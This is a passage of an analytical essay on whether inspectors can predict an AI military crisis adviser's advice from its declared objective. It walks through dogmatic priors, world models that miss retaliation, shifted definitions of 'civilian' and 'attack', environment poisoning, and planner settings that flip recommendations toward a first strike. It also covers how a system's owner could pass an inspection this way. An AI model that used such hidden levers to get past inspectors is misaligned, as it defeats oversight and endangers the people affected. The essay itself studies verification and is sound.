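Most importantly, the agent has to maximize expected utility. Some agents instead consider a range of probabilities and judge each action by the least favorable one. An adviser with a range from 2% to 8% would judge holding back as if the chance of attack were 8%, and the inspector would conclude that 8% was its belief. But the same adviser would use 2% to judge a plan that was useful only in an attack. Baccelli argues that choices can sometimes identify the beliefs of such agents even better than those of expected-utility maximizers, because the probabilities they act on vary from one option to another while the utilities stay the same. An inspector who assumed the wrong decision rule would still infer the wrong beliefs.

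Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a test that doesn't require determining u in advance. The questioner states the probabilities and asks the person to compare lotteries over combined outcomes such as "$50 and she has survived". The person's own beliefs then don't affect the answers, which show how much each outcome is worth to them in each state. Comparing these values with the person's ordinary bets gives the person's own probabilities. Karni and colleagues add that the questioner has to vary the stated probabilities. A 1983 version kept them fixed, and its result depended on which ones the questioner chose.

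This test would tell the two advisers apart. If both must assume that the chance of attack is 3%, the pessimistic adviser compares 300 expected deaths with 500 and holds back. The weighted adviser multiplies deaths in an attack by 4.26 and still recommends a strike. Baccelli cautions that nobody can act on beliefs they don't have, so the answers are statements about imaginary choices. For an AI system, the inspector would also have to establish that it used the 3% rather than its own estimate.

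### The dogmatic prior

So far the prior has covered two states, and a table has listed the results of each action. A system that must learn what its actions do needs a far wider prior, one that covers whole environments. Each environment specifies everything the system would observe after any sequence of actions. Such a prior can make an action look best even when no belief about the attack alone could.

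*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of prior can change the behavior of AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment some positive probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of what a learner with unlimited computing power would do. Its planner has no flaws, unlike the fixed list of actions in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

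Leike and Hutter's theorem applies to any computable policy π, however foolish or aggressive. Let ξ be an ordinary prior for AIXI, and let ε be a small positive number. Let V be the expected future reward from following π, calculated under ξ, on a scale where 0 means no reward ever again and 1 means the maximum reward at every step. They prove that there is another prior, ξ′, which also gives every computable environment a positive probability, such that if an agent using ξ′ has followed π so far and V is above ε, its only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

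The proof builds ξ′ from two pieces. Half the prior goes to a special world, ν. While the agent does what π prescribes, everything in ν happens with the same probabilities as under ξ. After the first deviation, the reward in ν is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "going to hell". A further ε/2 goes to ξ itself. The weights in this theory may add up to less than 1, so what counts is each piece's share of the total. The share of ν is

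½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1+ε).

While the agent follows π, everything it observes is exactly as probable under ν as under ξ, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their shares. The share of ν stays at 1/(1+ε) however long the agent follows π.

Deviating from π earns no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Since ξ has weight ε/(1+ε) in the mixture, the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Following π has value V under both ν and ξ, and V is above ε by assumption, so the agent follows π.

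With ε at 0.05, for example, the special world gets 95.2% of the prior probability. Suppose π is worth 0.10, while another action would be worth 0.90 under the ordinary prior. The agent values that action at 0.90 × 0.05/1.05, or about 0.04, so it stays with π. It reasons correctly from its prior, and nothing in its reward function favors π. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior the *dogmatic prior* because it can make the agent conform to any ideology.

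Such an agent can do very badly. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of a binary digit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third digit right, while random guessing would get about half right. If the agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines, the prior can keep it at any machine that pays something. Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent that maximizes reward over a fixed number of steps, every policy is the only optimal one under some prior.

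For the crisis adviser, π might be "recommend a strike after every alarm". Under the matching dogmatic prior, the adviser is almost certain that failing to recommend a strike after even one alarm would lead to disaster. Its reward could be humane, such as the share of the population alive each day, and an inspector could confirm all the code that computes it.

### What loosens its hold

The theorem guarantees obedience to π only while V stays above ε. In the example with ε at 0.05, if the agent came to expect only 0.03 from following π, it would abandon π for the action it values at 0.04. This possibility is a weak safeguard even when the objective is humane. If the reward is the share of people alive, V falls below 0.05 only when the adviser expects π to leave almost everyone dead.

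A short horizon also helps. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at guessing digits under any of these priors, because threats about what happens later have no effect on it. But a short horizon is little use for an adviser on war, because an adviser that ignored everything after the next step would be dangerous for other reasons.

The main remedy is exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they do. If a single deviation brings any reward, the agent has observed something that has zero probability in ν, and the share of ν drops to zero. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever of these priors it starts from. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a similar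 result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. With ε at 0.05, about one pick in 21 would come from outside ν, and some of those would lead the agent to deviate.

However, Leike and Hutter note that to explore, BayesExp has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also holds if the agent falls into a trap, a part of the environment that it cannot leave, and does as well as possible there. If every mistake can be undone, Bayesian agents that plan far enough ahead learn to act well without any added exploration. In war, some mistakes cannot be undone. An adviser that is nearly certain that restraint means destruction could learn otherwise only if its side showed restraint, and few commanders would accept advice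 to try restraint as an experiment.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but they know of no definition of "natural" that would exclude it. A universal prior comes from a choice of programming language, with shorter programs getting more probability. One could demand that the language be easy to translate into some standard one, though someone would still have to choose the standard. Running the dogmatic language on the standard one takes extra program length that grows with the complexity of π and ε, so little is needed for a prior that enforces a simple policy such as "always strike after an alarm". Running the standard language on the dogmatic one takes only 5 extra bits when ε is 0.05.

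They also say that the result applies to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, if the prior can be reweighted freely. The result shows that such priors are possible, but doesn't establish how often they arise by accident in real systems. Their frequency matters less to an inspector when the party under inspection chose the prior. Even then, the system must have a prior that someone can identify, and neural networks seldom do. Human strategy provides a milder example. A general staff that has always answered alarms with mobilization may be convinced that the enemy would have attacked otherwise, and decades of peace will seem to confirm it.

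Leike and Hutter describe a second construction, the *indifference prior*, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent can press 0 or 1 at each step, and believes that a random string of m digits determines whether the environment reverses each choice before it takes effect. Whatever the agent presses, every sequence of m digits is equally likely to take effect. The agent concludes that nothing it does makes a difference, so every policy is optimal. Its behavior then depends entirely on how its planner breaks ties. Two systems with the same objective and the same prior could behave in opposite ways because one picks the first action on the list and the other picks the last. The construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the prior stays the same.

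### How long a skewed prior lasts

Ordinary experience corrects many other unwelcome priors. How long this takes depends on a number that a statement of the adviser's current belief would leave out.

Suppose the adviser thinks there is some constant but unknown chance of attack in each period, and starts with an estimate of 8%. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a *Beta distribution*, which has a mean and a strength. The strength, n, works like a number of imaginary past periods. An adviser with a mean of 8% and a strength of 100 behaves as if it had already seen 8 attacks in 100 periods. After k real periods without an attack, its estimate is

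0.08n / (n + k).

The adviser stops recommending a strike when this falls below 5%, which happens when k is greater than 0.6n.

| Strength of the prior | Quiet periods before the estimate falls below 5% | Time, if a period is one week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 6 | 7 weeks |
| 100 | More than 60 | 14 months |
| 1,000 | More than 600 | 11½ years |

All three advisers have the same objective and give 8% if asked on the first day. An inspector who thinks that figure is too high, whether it is a distortion or an honest estimate, also needs to know how strong the prior behind it is. Evidence will correct the weakest prior before a treaty's first review, but the strongest may still be uncorrected when the treaty ends.

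Real attacks slow the correction. If they occur in 2% of periods, the expected estimate after k periods is (0.08n + 0.02k)/(n + k), which falls below 5% only after n periods. Correcting the strongest prior would therefore take about 19 years of weekly data.

These figures also assume that the adviser's side holds back and watches. But at 8%, the adviser recommends a strike. If its commanders follow the advice, they never find out whether the rival would have stayed quiet, and k stops growing. The evidence that would correct the estimate accumulates only while humans overrule the system or another consideration prevents a strike.

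### Agreement about events, disagreement about alternatives

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to imply that differences between priors eventually disappear. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* uses it to answer whether two agents with different priors who watch the same data forever will come to agree. They will, if neither rules out anything that the other considers possible. More precisely, if P and Q are the two priors and every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, then with probability 1 according to Q, their forecasts for the entire future converge. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the result as applying to rational agents who are "not too opinionated".

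The theorem's condition excludes an adviser with a Beta prior. Such an adviser spreads its belief over a continuum of rates, so it gives zero probability to the exact statement "attacks will occur in 2% of periods in the long run". Leike shows that a weaker kind of agreement is still possible in such cases. An adviser using Laplace's rule, which is the Beta prior with a mean of one half and a strength of 2, learns to forecast the next few observations correctly whatever the true rate is, and the same reasoning applies to the priors in the table. Both results are about the limit, and neither gives a date by which two rivals will agree.

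This is some comfort for two states that share their warning data. Their systems might start with very different estimates of how often the other side moves missiles or puts bombers on alert, but if they keep watching the same events, they should end up with nearly the same forecasts.

The data, however, include only what happened. An *off-path event* would happen only if a system took an action it never takes, so it is never observed. Hutter proved in 2005 that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy. Leike and Hutter stress that nothing similar holds for actions AIXI does not take. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case, since ν and ξ agree on every forecast from the first day as long as the agent follows π, but differ completely about everything else.

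Two advisers could thus read the same intelligence reports for thirty years and give the same odds on next week's troop movements. If both sides had mobilized at every alarm in those years, one adviser might still be sure that staying calm would have led to an attack, and the other that it would have led to nothing, with no evidence in the reports against either view.

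## World models: errors that ordinary forecasting never exposes

In most crises nobody has tried a first strike, so the adviser depends on its world model to forecast what would follow one. So far that forecast has been a fixed 500 deaths, with no response from the rival. Suppose instead that a first strike carries a 30% chance of retaliation, which would kill 10,000 people. Suppose also that the inspector and the inspected party share a prior that puts the chance of an attack at 20% if the adviser's side holds back.

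Holding back now leads to 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths, and striking first leads to 500 + 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,500, so the adviser recommends holding back. If someone deletes the link between striking and retaliation, or if the model never contained it, striking first seems to cause only 500 deaths, so the adviser recommends striking first.

| World model | Holding back | Striking first | Recommendation | Chance of attack above which it recommends a strike |
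|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retaliation | 2,000 | 3,500 | Hold back | 35% |
| Without retaliation | 2,000 | 500 | Strike first | 5% |

Both rows use the same objective and the same estimate of the rival's intentions. The advice can also change when the model keeps the link. The two actions have the same expected value when the chance of retaliation is 15%, so an estimate of 10% would also produce a recommendation to strike.

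None of this affects the adviser's forecasting record. Each week it gives a probability that the rival will attack, and by the end of the week everyone knows whether the rival did. The two models differ only in what they predict after a first strike, and there has been no first strike, so they give the same probability every week. An inspector could score ten years of these forecasts and find the two records identical. Asking the adviser what it expects after a strike would reveal the difference, but the inspector would have no record to check the answer against.

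### How an honest model loses the link

A developer can end up with such a model by accident. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes P(Y | A), the probability of an outcome Y in cases where someone took action A, from P(Y | do(A)), the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make A happen. These probabilities differ when whatever led people to act also affected the result.

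In a hypothetical record of 100 first strikes, 80 hit weak rivals, of whom 4 retaliated, and 20 hit strong rivals, of whom 6 retaliated. A model with no variable for the rival's strength estimates a 10% chance of retaliation. This is accurate for the record and for any future set of strikes with the same mix of targets. But the rival in the crisis is strong, so the right figure is 30%. Using 10%, the adviser expects a strike to cause 1,500 deaths, fewer than the 2,000 from holding back, and recommends striking.

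Robert Lucas criticized a related error in economics, which is to forecast the effects of a policy change as if people would go on behaving as before. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, illustrate it with a peasant who can eat seed corn worth one unit or plant it and harvest four. The ruler takes one unit in peacetime and all four in war, which occurs half the time. Planting leaves the peasant 1.5 units on average, so the peasant plants. An econometrician notices that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes only one, and recommends high taxes every year. Under that policy, the peasant eats the seed and revenue falls to zero. The econometrician's data were correct, but the model omitted the peasant's response to tax policy.

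That mistake becomes apparent once the ruler acts on it. Fudenberg and Levine contrast it with false beliefs that prevent the act that would refute them. In one such example, an agency believes that a country which denies foreign investors a monopoly will get no investment. The data fit this belief, because whenever one country has refused, the investor has gone to its neighbor. If both countries refused, the investor would stay and both would be better off, but the agency never tries a joint refusal. The agency is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each party does what seems best given its beliefs, and nothing that happens as a result contradicts them.

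The missing retaliation link is like the corn tax error, since it prompts the act that would test it. That test would harm the country struck, and it would probably fail to expose the error, because in 70% of cases no retaliation would follow and the model would seem to have been right. An adviser with the opposite error, one that put the chance of retaliation at 90%, would hold back and never discover its mistake. A rival inspecting that adviser would have little reason to object.

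More informative feedback leaves less room for such errors. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, proves that in a broad class of games such feedback shrinks the set of stable patterns of play that unrefuted conjectures can support. Peacetime gives almost no feedback about retaliation, but a model can still correctly predict the result of an untried act by reasoning from motives. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the agency in their example would drop its false belief if it knew the investor's profits, because it could infer that investing would be profitable even without a monopoly. An adviser could similarly infer retaliation from the rival's forces and interests, and an inspector could check whether the adviser's model contains any such reasoning.

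### Accurate orbits, wrong gravity

Neural networks can learn to predict very well without learning the law behind what they predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on orbits it had never seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its force predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law, in which the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time.

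The network was tiny by current standards, and the test measures how it extrapolates from a little new data, which may differ from what it computes when it predicts an orbit. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity. But Vafa and colleagues' results show that near-perfect forecasts are weak evidence of a correct world model. They found something similar in networks trained on records of Othello games. When asked to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the networks could still do the task they were trained on.

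### Two models of one clinic

An experiment could reveal the mistake of an adviser with a missing link. Bellot and colleagues study an agent that makes no such mistakes.

The paper describes both the world and the agent's beliefs with *structural causal models*. Each model has a list of variables, a rule that computes each observed variable from others and from hidden background factors, and a probability for each combination of background factors. An *intervention* replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything observable there, whichever decision it makes. The paper assumes that the agent is competent, meaning grounded, and optimal, meaning that it maximizes expected utility according to its own model.

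In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. The hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. Two models of the clinic, A and B below, make the same predictions about everything that happens without the second drug.

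| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Good outcome without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 only | Neither | Treatment 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 only | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 only | Treatment 0 only |
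| Success of treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success of treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

For types 1 and 4, the drug changes nothing, so the models must agree. For the other three types, the data contain no case with a blood pressure of 1, so the models can differ. For patients on the drug, an agent using model A will choose treatment 1, and an agent using model B will choose treatment 0. Both agents have the objective of good patient outcomes, and both have made correct predictions for every patient so far.

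Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* between two decisions as the difference in their expected utility according to the agent's model. An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative beats it in every model that fits the data, so that the smallest possible gap is above zero. Let z be the value that the intervention imposes. When the observer knows nothing more about the patient, and outcomes are either good or bad, decision d rules out decision d* exactly when

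P(z and good outcome | d) − P(z and good outcome | d*) > 1 − P(z | d*).

The left side is d's lead over d* among cases where the variable would have the value z even without the intervention, as a share of all cases. The right side is the share of cases where the intervention would change the variable's value. We can rule out d* only if the left side is larger, because the outcomes in the remaining cases are unknown and could all favor d*.

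At the clinic, treatment 1 succeeds for both types whose blood pressure is already 1, which is 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 succeeds for only one of them, or 20%. The lead is 0.2 and the remainder is 0.6, so the agent might consider treatment 1 worse by as much as 0.4. In the other direction the lead is −0.2, so the agent might consider treatment 0 worse by as much as 0.8. The data therefore raise the smallest possible gap from −1 to −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0, but neither is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

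If the success rates among patients with a blood pressure of 1 stayed the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two thirds of all patients had that blood pressure without the drug. The proportions are far worse in a crisis, because if wartime conditions hold in 1% of recorded cases, the known lead cannot exceed 0.01 and the remainder is 0.99.

The bounds widen as the assumptions weaken. If the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the gaps become about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues a private measure of health that is good at least 90% of the time when the official measure is good, they become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the private measure relates to the official one, both return to −1. Both are also −1, regardless of the data, if the observer knows which variable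 will change but not how it will change or what the new conditions look like. But observing an agent that is grounded in several environments can narrow the bounds.

These figures show roughly how much verifying the objective helps an observer in this example. When the observer can confirm that the agent pursues the official measure, the figures change from −1 and −1 to −0.4 and −0.8. The observer gains information, but not enough to determine which treatment the agent will choose.

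*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots, proves that two models can agree on the probability of every result of every action and still disagree about what a different action would have done on a particular past occasion. Suppose half of all crises end in war whether a state mobilizes or waits. The same crises might end in war either way, or mobilizing might prevent war in half of the crises and cause it in the other half. No record can distinguish these possibilities, because each crisis happens only once. The difference doesn't matter to an adviser that minimizes expected deaths, since the averages are the same, but it does affect any review of whether a past mobilization prevented a war. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) answers such questions by assuming that changing the action changes the result by approximately the same amount every time. In the mobilization example, this assumption implies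 that the same crises end in war either way.

### Models that agree on every plan considered

Developers sometimes leave things out of a world model on purpose, often with good reason. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of its environment. A system with limited memory may do better if it models only what its choices depend on. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise.

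When a planner evaluates a policy π, it repeatedly computes an expression of the form

Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) v(s′) ],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and v is a function that gives each state a value, such as its expected future reward. This is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of wherever the step leads. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same result in every state for all of them. As long as the planner uses only those policies and functions, it makes no difference which model it has.

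A policy that never strikes first has π(strike | s) = 0 in every state, so the term containing the effects of a strike disappears. The models with and without retaliation are therefore value equivalent for all such policies. If a developer tests the adviser only on plans of this kind, the smaller model, which omits retaliation, will pass every test and use less memory. But an adviser using that model can misjudge a plan that includes a first strike.

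Grimm and colleagues show that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. For example, a model with ten states and three actions has 270 free numbers in its transition probabilities. If no policy in the set ever takes the third action, the 90 numbers that describe its effects can have any values, however many functions one adds. In principle, three policies are enough to determine the whole model if together they take every action in every state and there are ten independent functions to evaluate. But this requires comparing the model with the true effects of each action, and nobody knows the true effects of a first strike.

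The choice of functions also matters. If the declared objective counts only deaths, a model can treat two futures with equal death tolls as the same, even if a government survives in only one of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents this freedom to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage, and for an engineer it usually is. But an inspector who wanted to ask the adviser about the government's survival could not get an answer from such a model, because it doesn't represent the difference.

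An adversary could also change a training environment's dynamics deliberately. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can make a policy of the adversary's choosing optimal for the learner while the reward function stays the same. It is harder than changing the rewards and, unlike changing the rewards, is not always possible. The learner still plans correctly for the environment it has been given, much as an agent with a dogmatic prior reasons correctly from that prior.

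### What the words of an objective refer to

The adviser's objective is to minimize deaths, but the system cannot read deaths directly from the world. The word "death" has to correspond to some variable in its world model, as do words like "civilian" and "attack". Whoever decides what each variable includes also decides what the declared words apply to.

Using the original table, with no retaliation and a 2% chance of attack, suppose the objective is to minimize expected *civilian* deaths. If everyone counts as a civilian, holding back leads to 200 expected deaths and striking leads to 500, so the adviser recommends holding back. But suppose 400 of the 500 people a strike would kill are cooks, cleaners and builders at the rival's bases, and the model classifies anyone on a base as military. By that classification, a strike would kill only 100 civilians, so the adviser recommends striking,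 even though neither the wording of the objective nor any probability has changed.

The model's definition of "attack" can have a similar effect. Suppose it also includes large naval exercises near the border, so that the probability of an "attack" rises from 2% to 8%, while the model's estimate stays at 10,000 deaths per attack. Holding back then seems to result in 800 expected deaths, and the adviser recommends a strike. Its forecasts of "attacks" will look excellent if its owner scores them by the same definition. An inspector who saw only the 8% might mistake it for a pessimistic prior, when the model is using a broader definition of "attack" than the inspector is.

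The difficulty is greater when a system learns its own model, because the designer has to state the goal before knowing what variables the model will contain. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes writing the goal as a set of specifications, such as descriptions or pictures of people, which the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. Hibbard acknowledges that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Researchers call finding the right match *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

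A goal that matches an agent's world model can also stop matching when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model with a better one in which its goal is no longer defined. For example, an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms might adopt quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects. De Blanc proposes mapping each state of the new model to states of the old one, then applying the old goal. The mapping depends only on how well each model can simulate the other and predict what the agent will see, not on the names of the states.

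De Blanc tried this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five. The best mapping found in ten attempts sends the new right-hand end to the old one, as expected, and splits the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the translated goal would assign full value to the new fourth position and about half to the new third. That is a reasonable answer, but other mappings would give different ones, and the original goal does not determine which is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

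*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the AI researcher John Wentworth, traces the difficulty to *latent variables*, quantities that a model infers but never observes directly. People care about many such quantities. They may want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy, whatever they themselves believe about those strangers. But latent variables exist only within a model and may correspond to nothing outside it. For example, if there are no ghosts, no state of the world can satisfy a person's wish for ghosts to be happy.

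The essay imagines an AI system that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds. People reject worlds where they see mass graves in the news, and the system concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news. A crisis adviser could similarly substitute reported deaths for actual deaths. In peacetime, in a country with good records, the two numbers are nearly the same, so training data may not show which one the model's variable tracks. The numbers diverge in a war, where a strike that destroyed hospitals and newsrooms would raise actual deaths while lowering reported deaths.

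The words in an objective can't mean just anything. Wentworth thinks that some latent variables correspond to real patterns, such as trees, which even an alien could learn to recognize because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. "Death" is probably closer to "tree" than "civilian" is, since the line between civilians and combatants is partly a matter of law. Current language models can also predict very well how people use all three words. But even if a system can explain what "civilian" means, its planner may not be minimizing the deaths of the people it described.

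An inspector could ask for definitions along with the objective, then check how the system classifies a list of difficult cases. This would probably catch the problems with the cooks and the naval exercises, but it would miss a variable that matches the ordinary meaning of "death" in every listed case and departs from it only when the hospitals stop reporting.

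## Planners: how search, horizon and attitude to risk change the outcome

Suppose the inspector has established that the objective is genuine and that "death" means what it should, and both sides accept the adviser's probabilities and its forecasts for each action. The adviser still has to come up with options, work out where they lead, compare them and stop at some point. These steps are the planner in the narrow sense, and an owner can alter any of them without changing the objective or any belief. The planners below all try to reduce deaths, unlike the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which ignores its reward function.

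### Options that never come up

Suppose the adviser believes the chance of attack is 8%, and a third option, a hotline call to the rival, would cut that chance to 0.5% and expected deaths to 50. An adviser that compared all three options would recommend the call. If its search generates only military options, it compares 800 expected deaths from holding back with 500 from a strike, and recommends the strike.

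The inspector would not find the problem by checking the adviser's beliefs. If asked what a hotline call would lead to, the adviser would correctly forecast 50 deaths, because its world model includes the call. Only its search leaves the call out. To find the omission, the inspector would need a record of the options the adviser compared before each recommendation, or access to the procedure that generates those options.

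An inspector who saw only the recommendation could also misjudge the objective. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper bag with more peanuts concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, an inspector who assumed that the adviser had considered the hotline would conclude that the adviser prefers 500 deaths to 50.

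Mistakes of this kind are often harmless. Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that learned from demonstrated routes across a grid while holding various false assumptions about which routes the demonstrator could have chosen. The median loss was zero for every type of false assumption. By far the worst losses came when the robot wrongly thought the demonstrator could have chosen the best route and also overlooked some routes the demonstrator could have chosen. The hotline case involves the first of these errors, since the best option was never available to the adviser.

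The list of options considered seems to matter a great deal in language models too. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row on a 36-square board, and used the written reasoning of 14 of them to reconstruct which moves each had considered. Models that considered more first moves won more games, while looking further ahead made no additional difference. For models that considered only a few moves, knowing which ones helped a lot in predicting their choice. These results come from a single game and from models that are now old.

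### How far ahead the search looks

The version of the crisis with a 20% chance of attack and a 30% chance of retaliation shows what a search can miss. Suppose an attack would come within a week and retaliation the week after.

| Period the search covers | Deaths from holding back | Deaths from striking first | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 500 | Hold back |
| One week | 2,000 | 500 | Strike first |
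| Two weeks | 2,000 | 3,500 | Hold back |

The world model is the same in every row and includes retaliation. The one-week search stops before reaching the retaliation, so the adviser behaves as if the model left it out. An inspector would have to know the search depth to predict the recommendation. Many planners also assign a rough score to outcomes beyond the last step they examine. The inspector would need to know that scoring rule too, because it could account for retaliation that the search doesn't reach.

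Horizon also affects how much a declared objective can tell anyone. In a theorem from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, the reward function stays fixed while the transition probabilities T vary freely. The theorem counts the policies that are optimal under at least one T. If the discount factor β is 0, only the immediate reward matters, and exactly one policy qualifies (assuming no ties for the best immediate reward). As β rises, the set of qualifying policies never loses a member. When β is close enough to 1, the set contains at least

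|A|^(|S| − 2)

policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that the highest reward is not available in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

Much like the dogmatic prior, the proof uses a world in which any departure from the chosen policy leads to a permanently worse state. If the discount factor β is near 1, that permanent loss outweighs any immediate gain. Errors or distortions in the world model can therefore change behavior most when the horizon is long. If a system maximizes only its next reward, the reward function determines nearly all of its behavior, so a declared objective is most informative for systems that plan very little.

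Jiang and colleagues also distinguish two discount factors that a declaration could easily confuse. One is part of the problem and is used to evaluate a policy, while the other is a planner setting and may have a different value. Suppose the declared objective counts every death equally, regardless of when it happens, but the planner discounts by 1% a day. At the 8% belief, an attack 60 days away adds only 438 to the total for holding back, less than the 500 for a strike today, so the adviser recommends holding back. If the attack were less than 47 days away, it would recommend a strike. The same discount would also reduce the weight given to retaliation that came months after a strike. The declared objective contains no discount, so an inspector who read it would still have to ask for the planner's setting.

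### Ties and stopping rules

Rounding makes exact ties between options common. If the planner rounds its totals to the nearest 100 deaths, holding back and striking first come out equal whenever it estimates the chance of attack at between 4.5% and 5.5%. Within that range, whether it recommends war or peace depends on a tie-breaking rule such as "take the first option on the list". Under the indifference prior, such a rule determines every recommendation. The inspector would have to know the rounding and the rule, or be able to shuffle the list and see whether the advice changes.

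Stopping rules matter more often. Suppose the adviser evaluates holding back, then a strike, then the hotline call, and recommends the best option so far when its time runs out. It recommends a strike if it has time for two evaluations and the call if it has time for three. A planner that stops at the first option below 600 expected deaths would never reach the call, even with unlimited time. An inspector would need to know the order of evaluation, the stopping rule, and the time limit that will apply in a real crisis, because a demonstration without a deadline could produce the hotline call every time even if the adviser would recommend a strike under that limit.

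### How the planner treats uncertainty

So far every planner has compared expected deaths, but some planners also penalize uncertainty about large losses. A standard formula of this type is

(1/θ) log E[exp(θ × deaths)],

where E is the average over what might happen and the positive number θ sets the strength of the penalty. When θ is close to zero, the formula gives expected deaths. For small θ, it adds roughly θ/2 times the variance.

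Return to the original table, without retaliation, and to a 2% chance of attack that both sides accept. By expected deaths, holding back wins by 200 to 500. Suppose instead that the planner minimizes the formula above with θ × 10,000 = 2, so that 1/θ is 5,000. A strike leads to 500 deaths whatever the rival does, so its value stays at 500. The value of holding back is

5,000 × log(0.98 + 0.02 × e²) = 5,000 × log(1.1278) ≈ 601.

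The adviser recommends a strike, although nobody has altered a belief. The change happens when θ × 10,000 passes about 1.7.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent have long studied a decision maker who has a model but fears that it is somewhat wrong, a problem that engineers call robust control. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006), this person plans as if against an opponent who can shift the probabilities in the most harmful direction. Relative entropy measures how far the opponent has moved from the original probabilities P to new ones Q:

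D(Q‖P) = Σₛ Q(s) log[Q(s)/P(s)].

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The paper links games of this kind to the risk-sensitive formula. For the adviser, the link is the identity

(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θ × deaths)] = max over Q of {E_Q[deaths] − (1/θ) D(Q‖P)}.

The proof of this equation uses the probabilities Q\*, obtained by multiplying each P(s) by exp(θ × deaths in s) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For any Q, the expression in braces equals the left side minus (1/θ) D(Q‖Q\*). The relative entropy D(Q‖Q\*) is never negative and is zero when Q = Q\*, so the expression reaches its maximum there, and that maximum equals the left side.

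For the option of holding back, the chance of attack under Q\* is 0.148/1.128, or about 13%. At that probability, holding back would lead to 1,310 expected deaths. Subtracting the penalty of 709 for departing from 2% leaves 601. So we can describe the same adviser as believing the chance of attack is 2% and disliking risk, or as acting on a 13% chance and subtracting a penalty from the expected deaths.

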